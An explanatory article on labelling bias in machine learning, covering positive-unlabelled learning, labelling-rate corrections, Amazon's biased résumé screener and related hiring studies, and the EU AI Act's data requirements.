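# Labelling bias in machine-learning training data: when only the good examples are marked

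## How an unmarked example comes to count as a bad one

Labelling bias is a systematic error in the labels on a machine-learning model's training data. One form arises when people mark only the examples they expect to be good, and the training procedure counts every unmarked example as bad. For example, a recruiter might star the applications worth a second look without marking the others "unsuitable". A program that later reads the file then treats every application without a star as rejected.

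A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes using a rule learned from training examples. Each example pairs a description of a case, such as a job applicant's schooling, past jobs and years of experience, with a label, which is treated as the right output for that case. A training algorithm adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that a case is a good one, and the user picks a cutoff above which an applicant gets an interview. In the training data, the label is the only record of whether an applicant is actually suited to the job. If the labels are systematically wrong, more examples labelled the same way or a better algorithm will reproduce the errors more faithfully.

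A related habit in programming is testing only the happy path, the run in which nothing goes wrong. For example, a customer types a valid card number, no validation rule raises an error, and the payment goes through. There is one such path, but a payment can fail in many ways. A happy-path test can show that the software meets its requirements under those conditions, but it does not show how the software handles an expired card, and it does little to find hidden bugs.

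It is easy to take the same shortcut when tagging data. A developer who wants a model to recognise good applications starts by collecting good ones, since applications can be bad in many ways and marking the bad ones seems unproductive. At least one editorial has applied the phrase "happy path" to this way of tagging. The problem is in one respect worse than in software testing. A careful engineer can list an untested branch of a program as untested, but an untagged application usually acquires a value, because the database column has to hold something and a blank becomes a zero.

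### What to do with the unmarked

A developer with a file of marked and unmarked examples can label the unmarked ones zero, which counts them as bad, but can also drop them, or keep them and treat their class as unknown.

Treating unmarked examples as bad is called the negativity assumption. In their survey of the field, *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2020) describe it as the simplest and most naive choice, and note that people often make it even though it obviously does not hold. It is attractive because it gives every example a label, so any standard training method will run. Builders of knowledge bases, which are large collections of facts extracted automatically from text, call it the closed-world assumption, meaning that any fact absent from the collection is assumed to be false.

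Dropping the unmarked examples avoids falsely labelling some of them bad, but it leaves only one class in the file. A standard classifier can fit such a file perfectly by labelling every example good. Methods for "one-class classification" instead draw a boundary around the good examples, but they lose the useful evidence in the unmarked ones. Bekker and Davis point out that if every good example is equally likely to be marked, a region with many unmarked examples and few marked ones is probably bad, which the marked examples alone would not show. Dropping makes more sense for what statisticians call selective labels, where an earlier decision determined which outcomes, good or bad, anyone could observe. For example, a court learns only how released defendants behave.

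Positive-unlabelled learning treats the unmarked examples as unknown, training a classifier on examples marked good plus unmarked ones that may belong to either class. The term dates from the early 2000s. Such data occur wherever a record holds only positive facts. A shop's list of purchases, for example, leaves out whatever else the customer wanted. They also occur where people have a reason to conceal something. Bekker and Davis cite research in which self-reports understated smoking by up to 47%, so a "no" on the form is effectively an unmarked answer.

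A missing mark differs in two ways from ordinary missing data, such as a skipped income question on a survey. If respondents skip the question at random, the completed forms still represent everybody. Marks cannot be missing at random, because every truly bad example lacks one and only some of the good ones do, so the absence of a mark depends on what the mark would have recorded. A skipped question also leaves a blank that an analyst can count. Once missing marks have been turned into zeros, a missed positive (a truly good example labelled as bad) looks exactly like a true negative.

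Missing marks differ from random labelling mistakes because they only mislabel good examples as bad, never the reverse. A clerk who presses the wrong key on one form in ten mislabels good and bad examples at the same rate, so an example with a true probability p of being good is labelled good with probability 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. This pulls the probabilities towards the middle but keeps them in the same order, so with enough data the clerk's mistakes do little harm to a ranking.

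### The labelling rate

Write x for the description of an example, y for its true class (1 if good, 0 if bad) and s for the mark (1 if somebody marked it, 0 if nobody did). Bekker and Davis define

e(x) = Pr(s=1 | y=1, x),

the probability that a truly good example with description x receives a mark. Their term for it is the propensity score; "labelling rate" is plainer. Its average over all the good examples is the overall labelling rate, c = Pr(s=1 | y=1). A marked example is either good or bad, so

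Pr(s=1 | x) = Pr(s=1 | y=1, x) · Pr(y=1 | x) + Pr(s=1 | y=0, x) · Pr(y=0 | x).

Positive-unlabelled learning assumes that nobody marks a bad example as good. The second term is then zero, and what remains is

Pr(s=1 | x) = e(x) · Pr(y=1 | x).

A model trained under the negativity assumption learns the left-hand side, the probability that an example is marked, but its user wants Pr(y=1 | x), the probability that the example is good. The model's score is the probability the user wants multiplied by the probability that the annotators would mark the example if it were good.

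If e(x) is the same constant c for every good example, a model trained under the negativity assumption gives each example a score equal to c times the true probability. Multiplying by a positive constant doesn't change the order, so the model still ranks examples correctly. Dividing its scores by c recovers the true probabilities, a result that Bekker and Davis credit to a 2008 paper by Charles Elkan and Keith Noto. A user who needs only a yes or a no can instead multiply the cutoff by c, so that 0.5 becomes 0.25 when half the good examples are marked.

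Marking is rarely constant, though. Whether somebody clicks on an advertisement depends on its position on the page as well as on the person's interest. When e(x) varies, each score shrinks by its own factor, so the order can change. If people mark clear cases more readily than doubtful ones, so that e(x) rises with the true probability, then the product rises too and the order stays the same, although dividing every score by one constant will not recover the probabilities. In an example from Bekker and Davis, e(x) does not follow the true probability in this way, because a professional athlete in a contract year may keep quiet about a minor injury for reasons unrelated to how likely the injury was. Reviewers who overlook one group of applicants more than another cause the same problem.

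### Two groups of 500 applicants

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, groups A and B each have 500 people, 250 of them suited. Reviewers mark 80% of the suited people in group A and 20% of those in group B. To keep the arithmetic simple, the group is the only feature in the file. Under the negativity assumption, the model learns the share of marked people in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
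|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Truly suited | 250 | 250 |
| Marked | 200 | 50 |
| Missed positives | 50 | 200 |
| Score the model learns | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Score divided by the average rate, 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Score divided by the group's own rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Across both groups, 250 of the 500 suited applicants are marked, so c is 0.5 and the adjusted cutoff is 0.25. Everyone in group A clears this cutoff, while everyone in group B falls below it, including the 250 who are suited. Dividing the scores by 0.5 gives 0.80 for group A, which is too high, and 0.20 for group B, which is too low, so group A still ranks above group B. No single divisor can correct both groups because their labelling rates differ. Dividing each group's score by its own rate works, but it requires knowing both rates.

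If the reviewers instead mark 50% of the suited people in each group, they mark 125 in each. The model learns 0.25 for both groups, the adjusted cutoff treats them equally, and dividing by the marking rate of 0.5 gives the true rate, 0.50. The total numbers of marks and missed positives are the same as in the uneven version, so the harm there came from how the marks were distributed between the groups.

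Adding more features would make the effect harder to see but would not remove it. Each score would still be the applicant's probability of being suitable multiplied by 0.2 in group B or 0.8 in group A. An applicant from group B whose record makes suitability certain would score 0.20, the same as an applicant from group A with a one in four chance of being suitable. Deleting the group column does not help much if other columns, such as school or postcode, predict group membership.

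### Why a test set labelled the same way looks fine

Developers check a model on a test set, which is a batch of examples held back from training. If the same reviewers marked that batch, it has the same kind of missed positives. In a fresh set of 1,000 applicants marked at the uneven rates, the scores of 0.40 and 0.10 match the share of marks in each group, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. With the cutoff at 0.25, it approves all of group A and rejects all of group B. Measured against the marks, 200 of its approvals and 450 of its rejections are correct, an accuracy of 65%. Measured against the true classes, 250 of each are correct, an accuracy of 50%. Tossing a coin for each applicant would be right half the time by either measure. A developer who compared the model with the coin on this test set would therefore choose the model, which excludes group B.

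Researchers often summarise a ranking by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen good example scores above a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model in the uneven example has an AUC of 0.70 when scored against the marks and 0.50 when scored against the truth.

For constant marking, Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derived a correction. If α is the share of truly good examples among the unmarked, then

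true AUC = (measured AUC − α/2) / (1 − α).

A measured AUC of 0.80 with α at 0.2 corresponds to a true AUC of 0.875. When positives are marked evenly, any model that does better than guessing looks worse than it is, because the test counts its high scores for missed positives as errors. Uneven marking can instead make a model look better than it is. In the two-group example, where α is one third, the measured AUC is 0.70 and the formula raises it to 0.80, but the true AUC is 0.50.

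Research on positive-unlabelled learning has had its own version of this problem. Bekker and Davis noted in 2020 that researchers usually test their methods on fully labelled data, even though the methods are meant for data that isn't fully labelled. In *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that many methods also relied on known bad examples to choose their settings. They compared 17 methods on four datasets without using known bad examples for this purpose. No method did best in every test, and some of the early, simple ones did well.

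To choose between models, they recommend measures that need only marked and unmarked examples. One is the AUC calculated with unmarked examples counted as bad. They prove that, if marking is constant, a model with a higher expected value on this measure also has a higher true AUC. On the uneven two-group data, the model that excludes group B scores 0.70 on this measure and a coin flip scores 0.50, although their true AUC is the same.

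### Estimating a rate that nobody recorded

Once the labelling rate is known, the bias can be corrected by reweighting the data. If good examples are marked at rate e, each marked example represents 1/e good examples, of which 1/e − 1 went unmarked. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, therefore count each marked example twice, once as good with weight 1/e and once as bad with weight 1 − 1/e. The second weight is negative, so it cancels the good examples that were counted as bad because they were unmarked. In group B, each of the 50 marked applicants adds five to the good count and subtracts four from the bad count. This gives 250 good applicants and reduces the bad count from 450 to 250, which restores the true proportions.

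An error in the estimated rate directly changes the result. If the analyst estimates group B's rate at 0.1 when it is 0.2, the 50 marks stand for 500 people and the entire group looks suited. If the estimate is 0.4, the marks stand for 125 people.

Few organisations record the rate at which reviewers mark suited applicants, and it cannot be worked out from the marks alone. Fifty marks among 500 people could mean that reviewers marked 20% of 250 suited applicants or 80% of about 63. The same file is therefore consistent with an employer's belief that group B contains fewer suited people and with a critic's belief that reviewers overlook suited people in that group. Even if the rate is constant, estimating it requires an outside assumption. In the even version, the 125 marks per group fit a rate of 50% if half the applicants are suited, or 25% if all of them are.

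Bekker and Davis list several assumptions that would let us determine a constant labelling rate. The easiest to picture is an "anchor set", a region of the data in which every example is truly good, so the share of marked examples there equals the labelling rate. The two-group example has no such region. Elkan and Noto's estimator averages the scores of marked examples held back from training, and it works when the features separate good from bad cleanly. In the even version they do not, so the estimator returns 0.25 when the rate is 0.5. Dividing the scores by 0.25 would give every applicant a probability of 1 of being good.

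To handle a marking rate that varies, Bekker and colleagues assume that marking depends on only some of the features and that the analyst knows which. Their algorithm uses its current estimates of the rates and the classifier to compute how likely each unmarked example is to be good, refits both to those probabilities, and repeats until the estimates settle. On eight datasets with rates set between 0.2 and 0.8, it ranked examples significantly better overall than the negativity assumption and two constant-rate corrections did.

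The negativity assumption sometimes performed better than the constant-rate corrections. Those corrections are designed to produce the right proportion of good examples, but if they pick the wrong examples to reach it, they add false approvals to the false rejections. A correction based on a wrong assumption about how examples were marked can therefore give worse results than no correction.

Weng and Engelhard (2026) stress in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* that e(x) and Pr(y=1 | x) enter the calculation only as a product. An algorithm can scale one up and the other down, or swap them, and fit the marks equally well, so much depends on knowing the relevant features.

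In one simulation, 4,000 patients had four features, two that determined who would fall ill and two that determined how soon they were diagnosed. Half the ill patients left observation before their diagnosis and so went unmarked. Bekker and colleagues' method reached an AUC of 0.90 when the analyst specified which two features affected marking, matching a model trained on the true classes. When the method could use all four features to model both illness and marking, its AUC averaged 0.57. Ordinary logistic regression, which counted every undiagnosed patient as healthy, reached 0.81.

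In a variant where the timing of diagnosis did not depend on the features, logistic regression scored 0.90 and the unrestricted method fell to 0.24, reversing their ranking. Dates of diagnosis can substitute for the missing knowledge about the features. In the original simulation, a model that used the dates scored 0.89 without that knowledge. Many datasets of marked examples do not include these dates.

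In *PUe*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate the rates with a neural network and rescale the weights to sum to one, which removes any error common to all the weights. They report improvements of about 1 to 5% over the methods they build on. In one test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, 72% of the marks fell on one of four kinds of vehicle and 3% on another, and the accuracy of the best version rose from 84.5% to 87.0%. When the marks were spread evenly, accuracy was about 92% with or without PUe. The gain weakens when some kinds have hardly any marks, although those kinds most need the correction. Wang, Chen and colleagues also show that the estimated rates cannot be completely unbiased. In the 2025 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a different team, the marking was constant by design and an earlier version of PUe performed worse than most of its rivals.

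PUe has another limit. Its network learns to tell marked examples from unmarked ones, so it estimates the product e(x) · Pr(y=1 | x) rather than e(x) alone. The product can stand in for e(x) when good examples are unmistakable, as in photographs of lorries. For the two groups of applicants, the network would return 0.40 and 0.10, and the rescaled weights would assign half of the suited people to each group. That happens to be correct, but the result would be the same if group B contained only 50 suited people and the reviewers had marked all of them.

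Another approach is to collect more information from the markers. In *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) argue that existing methods for uneven marking need strong assumptions, such as that the two classes do not overlap or that e(x) has a particular mathematical form, and that performance drops sharply when these are false. They give each marked example a confidence, which is the probability that an example of that description is good. Since e(x) equals Pr(s=1 | x) divided by Pr(y=1 | x), a model trained on the marks provides the numerator and the confidence provides the denominator. A confidence of 0.5 on every marked applicant would give 0.40/0.5 and 0.10/0.5, which are the true values of e(x), 0.8 and 0.2. The confidences can all be too high or too low, as long as their order is right. If reviewers both overlooked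 group B and rated its members lower, the order would be wrong and the confidences would reintroduce the bias.

Comparing groups requires less than scoring individuals. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) introduced PURPLE, a method that estimates how much more common a condition is in one group than in another, even when the groups are labelled at different rates, without establishing how common it is in either. It assumes that people with the same features are equally likely to have the condition whichever group they belong to. For job applicants, this means assuming that equal qualifications mean equal suitability in both groups, which may be the point in dispute.

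Checking a small sample can replace much of the guesswork. Bekker and Davis mention a smaller, fully labelled dataset from the same field as one source for the missing quantity. In the two-group example, someone could randomly select 30 of group A's 300 unmarked applicants and 45 of group B's 450, and assess them properly. On average, 5 of the 30 and 20 of the 45 would be suited. Scaled up, that makes 50 missed positives in group A and 200 in group B, which gives labelling rates of 80% and 20%, subject to sampling error.

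## Résumé screening: Amazon's abandoned tool and a later experiment

The two groups of applicants above are invented. The best-known real case of a biased résumé screener is Amazon's. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters that the company had begun building programs to rate job applicants in 2014 and had given up on them by early 2017. Dastin relied on five anonymous sources who knew the project.

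A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, wanted software to search the web for people worth recruiting. The software gave candidates one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products. One of the five people said the hope was to feed in 100 résumés, get back the best five and hire them. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The models learned from patterns in résumés Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men.

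By 2015 Amazon had noticed that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to programming skills common among IT applicants, and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appear more often on male engineers' résumés. Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the gendered terms it had found, but nobody could guarantee that the models would not discriminate in some other way. Executives lost hope in the project, and the company disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

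Besides showing gender bias, the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and Dastin's sources said Amazon shut the project down when the results looked almost random. Amazon replied that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". The sources said recruiters had looked at the recommendations but had not relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that they had looked. It is therefore unknown whether any woman missed out on a job because of the tool.

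*Badly Trained AI*, an editorial on SQLServerCentral, a website for database professionals, blames the tool's bias on tagging. It suggests that a few people's prejudices probably decided which résumés counted as good or bad. It also suggests that developers tend to tag only the results they think are good, and so may unconsciously tag everything else as bad, "which appears to have happened to Amazon". The only evidence it gives for either idea is the news that the tool was biased.

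Dastin does not say how Amazon labelled the résumés, or whether anyone tagged them by hand. Later accounts differ. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* describes a tool that learned from ten years of Amazon's hiring decisions. Goodman's commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, describes software that learned from the résumés of Amazon's existing engineers. These are different labels, which might lead a tool to penalise the word "women's" for different reasons, or not to penalise it at all.

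### What each labelling would produce

Suppose Amazon had 1,000 past résumés, 800 from men and 200 from women, and the word "women's" appeared on 40 of the women's résumés and none of the men's. Suppose also that recruiters treated a woman's application the same whether or not it contained the word. A model that learns from this word alone compares the share of good examples among résumés with the word to the share among those without it.

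| Labelling | Good, with "women's" | Good, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hired against rejected; recruiters hire 10% of men and 10% of women | 4 of 40 (10%) | 96 of 960 (10%) |
| Hired against rejected; recruiters hire 10% of men and 5% of women | 2 of 40 (5%) | 88 of 960 (9%) |
| All past résumés against 1,000 web profiles, half of them women's | 40 of 140 (29%) | 960 of 1,860 (52%) |
| All past résumés against 1,000 web profiles, one fifth of them women's | 40 of 80 (50%) | 960 of 1,920 (50%) |

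If the label is hired or rejected and recruiters hire men and women at the same rate, the model learns no penalty, even though four résumés in five are men's, because the number of men doesn't change the share of either group that is hired. This holds only if the rates are equal among comparable applicants. If the women had stronger records than the men and recruiters still hired 10% of each, a model that took the records into account would mark women down. Chance also matters with only 40 résumés, since the number hired could easily be one or seven instead of four. Dividing the data among 500 models would increase the effect of chance, but the word would get a penalty in some models and a bonus in others.

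If recruiters hire women at half the men's rate, the model penalises the word. As with group B in the previous section, we can't tell from the file whether fewer of the women were suited or recruiters overlooked more of those who were. This version best fits the editorial's remark about prejudice.

The happy-path explanation fits better if the developers marked all past résumés as good and compared them with profiles from elsewhere. This version involves no rejections, and Amazon's recruiters could have treated women fairly, but the word still gets a large penalty because most of the good résumés came from men. The penalty disappears if the comparison profiles contain the same share of women as the good résumés. Goodman's account, in which software looks for résumés resembling those of current engineers, doesn't depend on comparison profiles, because any term that is rare in the good résumés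 makes a new résumé less similar to them.

Dastin's report contains evidence for both versions. It attributes the bias to the male majority among past applicants, which is enough to explain it only if the good examples were compared with a less male group. A tool for finding recruits on the web would also need to tell promising profiles from ordinary ones. But a model that separates applicants for technical jobs from a cross-section of the web should give programming skills a lot of weight, and Amazon's models gave them little. A model trained on a hired-or-rejected label would give common skills little weight because it compares IT applicants with each other. The low weight is only weak evidence, though, because standard text-processing methods discount words that appear in most documents, whatever the labels are.

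The editorial's diagnosis, that unmarked examples were counted as bad, would explain why suitable people ranked low, but not why the tool recommended so many unsuitable ones. That might have happened because the labels counted every past applicant as good, qualified or not. It might also have happened because there were too few résumés, since 50,000 terms give a model many chances to find accidental patterns. The editorial describes a real kind of error, and Amazon may have made it, but the published facts don't establish that it did.

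### Why deleting a word leaves the bias in place

Amazon's edits removed the effect of particular terms but did not change the labels. Suppose that, in the version where recruiters hire 10% of men and 5% of women, "executed" appears on 60% of men's résumés and 30% of women's. Within each sex, the word makes no difference to who gets hired. Across the whole file, however, recruiters hired 51 of the 540 people who used it (9.4%) and 39 of the 460 who did not (8.5%). A model without access to the applicant's sex will therefore score résumés containing "executed" slightly higher. Thousands of such words, each a weak clue to the applicant's sex, can together be a strong one.

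*Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) measured how much résumés reveal about an applicant's sex, using 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms. Parasurama and Sedoc paired men and women who had the same type of degree, the same field of study, similar skills, and experience within two years of each other, which left 348,000 résumés. They then trained classifiers to guess the applicant's sex and measured them by AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman.

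A simple word-counting classifier reached an AUC of 0.85 with nothing deleted. Deleting names, email addresses and links reduced it to 0.78, and deleting words such as "salesman" and "waitress" reduced it to 0.75. Deleting hobbies as well made almost no difference. A neural network that could also use context and writing style scored 0.82 on the same stripped résumés. The terms it relied on most included "eagle", "scout" and "forklift" for men and "ballet", "Wellesley" and "Pinterest" for women.

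Parasurama and Sedoc went on deleting the most revealing terms. The network's AUC was 0.72 after 10,000 deletions and 0.54, close to chance, after 40,000. They also trained a screening model to predict which applicants got a callback. Its accuracy held up until the AUC for guessing sex had fallen to about 0.7, and further deletions made it worse. The low AUCs may understate how well sex could still be guessed, because they did not retrain the network after each round of deletions. A new network might find clues that the old one had not used, as the first network did when it replaced the word counter.

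Deletion is thus a partial remedy at best. In Amazon's case the company neutralised a handful of terms out of about 50,000.

### Predicting the decision or predicting the result

A hired-or-rejected label records what recruiters decided, not whether they were right. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) prove that the same biased decisions can bias a model in opposite directions, depending on what developers train it to predict.

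Suppose a group of men and a group of women have identical résumés. In each group, a third of the people have a 90% chance of doing the job well, a third have a 60% chance and a third have a 30% chance. Managers can tell which third each person belongs to from impressions that are never recorded. They hire a man if his chance is at least 50%, but hire a woman only if hers is at least 80%. They therefore hire two thirds of the men and one third of the women.

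| What the model predicts | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Whether managers hired the person | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Good performance, counting everyone not hired as a failure | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Good performance, using only the people hired | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| True chance of good performance | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A model that predicts the managers' decisions inherits their bias. So does a model that predicts performance but counts everyone not hired as a failure, which is another form of the negativity assumption. Dropping the people who were not hired reverses the bias, because the managers hired only outstanding women, so women look better than men in the remaining data. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal and show that it grows as the managers become more biased.

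The reversal depends on conditions that may not hold. Managers must know something useful that the résumé leaves out. If they knew only what was in it, the people they hired would be no better than others with the same résumé, and the model would predict 0.60 for everyone. The performance record must also be free of bias, which is doubtful when it consists of the same managers' opinions. Rambachan and Roth assume that managers judge each person's prospects correctly on average but demand more from one group. Managers who hold false beliefs about a group may produce a different pattern.

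### A model that also seeks information

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, compared two ways of training a résumé screener on the records of a large, unnamed American company. The company received 88,666 applications for jobs in business and data analytics between January 2016 and April 2019. Its recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants from the form alone. The company hired about 10% of the people it interviewed.

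The researchers defined a good applicant as one who, if interviewed, would receive an offer and accept it. The company knew this outcome only for applicants it had interviewed, a problem known as selective labels. Li and colleagues note that screening products commonly handle this by predicting the recruiter's decision or by setting the outcome to zero for everyone who wasn't interviewed. They reject both approaches because each conflates a recruiter's decision with its quality.

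Of the 48,719 people who applied in 2016 and 2017, the company interviewed 2,617 and hired roughly 290. Filling in zeros for the other 46,102 would have labelled them all as failures. If one in a hundred of them would have been hired after an interview, about 460 of those labels would have been wrong, more than the total number of hires. Li and colleagues instead trained their models on the 2,617 people with known outcomes, then used them on the 39,947 people who applied from January 2018 onwards.

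Their first model, a standard one trained on past successes, was a logistic regression that ignored features with little predictive value. It used education, work history, demographic details and job type to estimate each applicant's chance of being hired, and picked those with the highest estimates. After every 100 applicants, the researchers added the new results and retrained the model. Its initial AUC was 0.64, so its estimates were far from precise.

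With this approach, if the company has interviewed very few people with a certain background, its estimate for them is based on very little data. If the estimate is low, the company doesn't interview them, so it never gets the results that could correct the estimate. Statisticians call the choice between using what is already known and gathering more information a "bandit" problem, after a gambler deciding which slot machines to try.

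The exploration model addresses this by adding a bonus for uncertainty:

score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × B,

where

B = √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)].

x is the list of the applicant's features, x̄ is the average list in the training data, and V measures how much evidence the data contain about each feature. With a single yes-or-no feature, such as a theatre degree, B is about 0.45 when 5 of 2,500 past examples have the degree and 0.04 when 500 do. The score is roughly the top of the range in which the applicant's true chance plausibly lies. Two applicants with the same estimate can therefore receive different scores, and the one whose background is rarer in the training data ranks higher. As more people with that background are interviewed, B shrinks. If they do badly in interviews, the estimate falls as well, and the model stops picking them.

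Both models selected the same number of applicants as the recruiters did. In the table, the hiring yield is the share of selected applicants who would be hired after an interview.

| | Applicants | Recruiters' choices | Past-success model | Exploration model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 13.3% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| White | 28.5% | 33.8% | 40.2% | 33.0% |
| Asian | 58.2% | 56.8% | 55.5% | 42.6% |
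| Women | 34% | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Hiring yield | unknown | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The past-success model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic people among those selected, while the exploration model more than doubled it. By these estimates, each model selected people who were much more likely to be hired than those the recruiters selected.

The figures for women are relevant to the Amazon case. Most of this company's applicants were men, but women were hired at about the same rate, making up 33% of applicants and 34% of hires. The past-success model did not penalise women and would have interviewed more of them than the recruiters did. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants and under 5% of hires, and the same model reduced their share. Both results match the hired-or-rejected rows of the table of labellings, where the penalty comes from the difference in hiring rates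 and not from the size of the majority.

Li and colleagues did not find bias reversal, although they trained only on people with known outcomes. One likely reason is that the recruiters had little information that was not in the data, since they never met applicants and the company's software reduced applications to a fixed set of fields. Another is that the outcome was itself a judgement by the company's staff.

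### Judging people whom nobody interviewed

The demographic figures are simple counts, since the company knew these details for all applicants. The hiring yields are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the models chose. Li and colleagues estimated the yields in several ways.

To compare the models with recruiters, they trained another model to predict recruiters' decisions and used its predictions to score how strongly recruiters favoured each applicant. Among applicants the company had interviewed, they then looked at those who ranked in the top half on one score but not the other. The company hired 16.7% of those who ranked in the top half only on the past-success model's score, and 7.5% of those who did so only on the recruiter score. For the exploration model, the figures were 16.6% and 6.3%. However, recruiters may do their useful work earlier, by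 rejecting hopeless applicants who then never appear in this comparison.

To estimate results for all applicants, the researchers reweighted the known results by the interview rate for each kind of applicant, much as the correction in the previous section reweights marks by the labelling rate. They could estimate the interview rate directly from the company's records. This method produced the yields of 32% and 27%. It works only if recruiters had no useful information beyond what the researchers recorded. Recruiters did see a little more, such as a university's name when the researchers had only its rank.

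The company assigned applications to recruiters at random, so Li and colleagues could check this assumption. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. If recruiters could detect weaknesses missing from the data, the applicants whom strict recruiters passed should have done better in interviews than those lenient recruiters passed. They did no better, and if anything did slightly worse.

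The random assignment also makes it possible to study borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter. Among these, the company hired 8.5% of those with above-median scores from the exploration model and 6.3% of those with lower scores, compared with 8.5% and 5.6% for the past-success model. This evidence needs fewer assumptions than the reweighting but is much less striking. If the two estimates in each pair are independent, the differences of 2.2 and 2.9 percentage points have standard errors of about 2.9 and 2.6 points, so chance could easily account for either. The past-success model's effect on the demographic mix is clearer. Black and Hispanic people made up 13.9% of the borderline applicants it scored low and 4.5% of those it scored high.

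### How far exploration is a remedy

Li and colleagues worked entirely from old records, so their models could learn only from applicants the company had already chosen to interview. If the exploration model picked 50 theatre graduates and the company had interviewed only 5 of them, the researchers could add only those 5 results. The model's estimates for theatre graduates would stay uncertain for longer, and it would keep picking them. If recruiters had chosen the best 5, the model would also overestimate the rest. The test with strict and lenient recruiters makes that overestimate less likely, but a live trial would settle the question.

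The records also cover only 16 months of use, during which neither model visibly learned anything. To see what might happen over a longer period, the researchers simulated a steady rise in the quality of Black applicants until all of them would have been hired if interviewed. The exploration model detected the change much sooner than the past-success model, which rarely chose Black applicants and so had few results to learn from. In simulations where the quality of a minority group fell, the exploration model sharply reduced the number it chose. The gain in diversity therefore lasts only if the interviews go well.

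The label is a bigger limit. Exploration can show a company how people from unfamiliar backgrounds do in its interviews, but it cannot correct interviewers who underrate them. Li and colleagues accept this and describe their results as a test of whether the models improve decisions by the company's own standards. There is little evidence about how hires performed later. Among the 180 with performance ratings, those with higher recruiter scores were less likely to get a top rating, while the two models' scores were not clearly related to getting one. Among the 233 with promotion records, those with higher exploration scores were more likely to be promoted. Both groups are small and include only people who had passed every earlier stage.

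The models used race, ethnicity and sex as features, which the law may not allow. When the researchers removed these from the exploration model, the Black and Hispanic share fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' level, and the estimated hiring yield dropped slightly. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Without the ethnicity field, Asian applicants no longer had a common feature that reduced their bonus, and their less common educational and work backgrounds counted for more.

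When Li and colleagues kept the past-success model but added a quota requiring its choices to match the demographic mix of the applicants, its estimated yield fell to about 10%, the same as the recruiters'. They attribute the drop to applying the quota separately to each batch of 100 applicants. The model had to choose about one Black or Hispanic applicant from each batch, even if the batch contained several strong ones or none.

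Unlike any statistical correction, exploration gives a company that has been treating unselected applicants as failures actual results for people it knew almost nothing about. It also means interviewing some weaker candidates, which may be why the exploration model's yield was 27% and the past-success model's was 32%. Interviewing a small random sample of rejected applicants would supply the same kind of information and be easier to analyse, but more of the interviews would go to people with poor prospects.

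Amazon has gone back to automated screening. In 2018 Dastin reported that the company still used a reduced version of the old tool for tasks such as removing duplicate profiles, and that a new team was trying automated screening again with a focus on diversity. Amazon now describes technology that assesses, during initial screening, how well candidates fit a role. It says that candidates who reach an interview this way are 24% more likely to get a positive result from their first round of interviews, and that it regularly tests its AI for fairness. The 24% figure covers only people who reached an interview, so it doesn't show how many suitable applicants the technology screened out.

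### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act classes certain recruitment systems as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the Act requires developers of these systems to have suitable practices for preparing data, including labelling and annotation. They must also state their assumptions, in particular about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A developer who treats every applicant who wasn't interviewed as unsuitable is making such an assumption and would have to state it.

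Developers must then look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, and take measures to prevent or reduce them. A screener that decides who gets an interview, and later learns from those interviews, is one such system. Developers must also identify gaps in the data and ways to address them. The datasets must be sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors.

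Article 10 neither forbids the negativity assumption nor requires anyone to estimate a labelling rate or interview a sample of rejected applicants. A company could formally comply by recording the assumption and giving reasons for it. It is unclear whether regulators will accept such reasons. Checking for missed positives in different ethnic groups also requires data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. The AI Act permits developers to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards.

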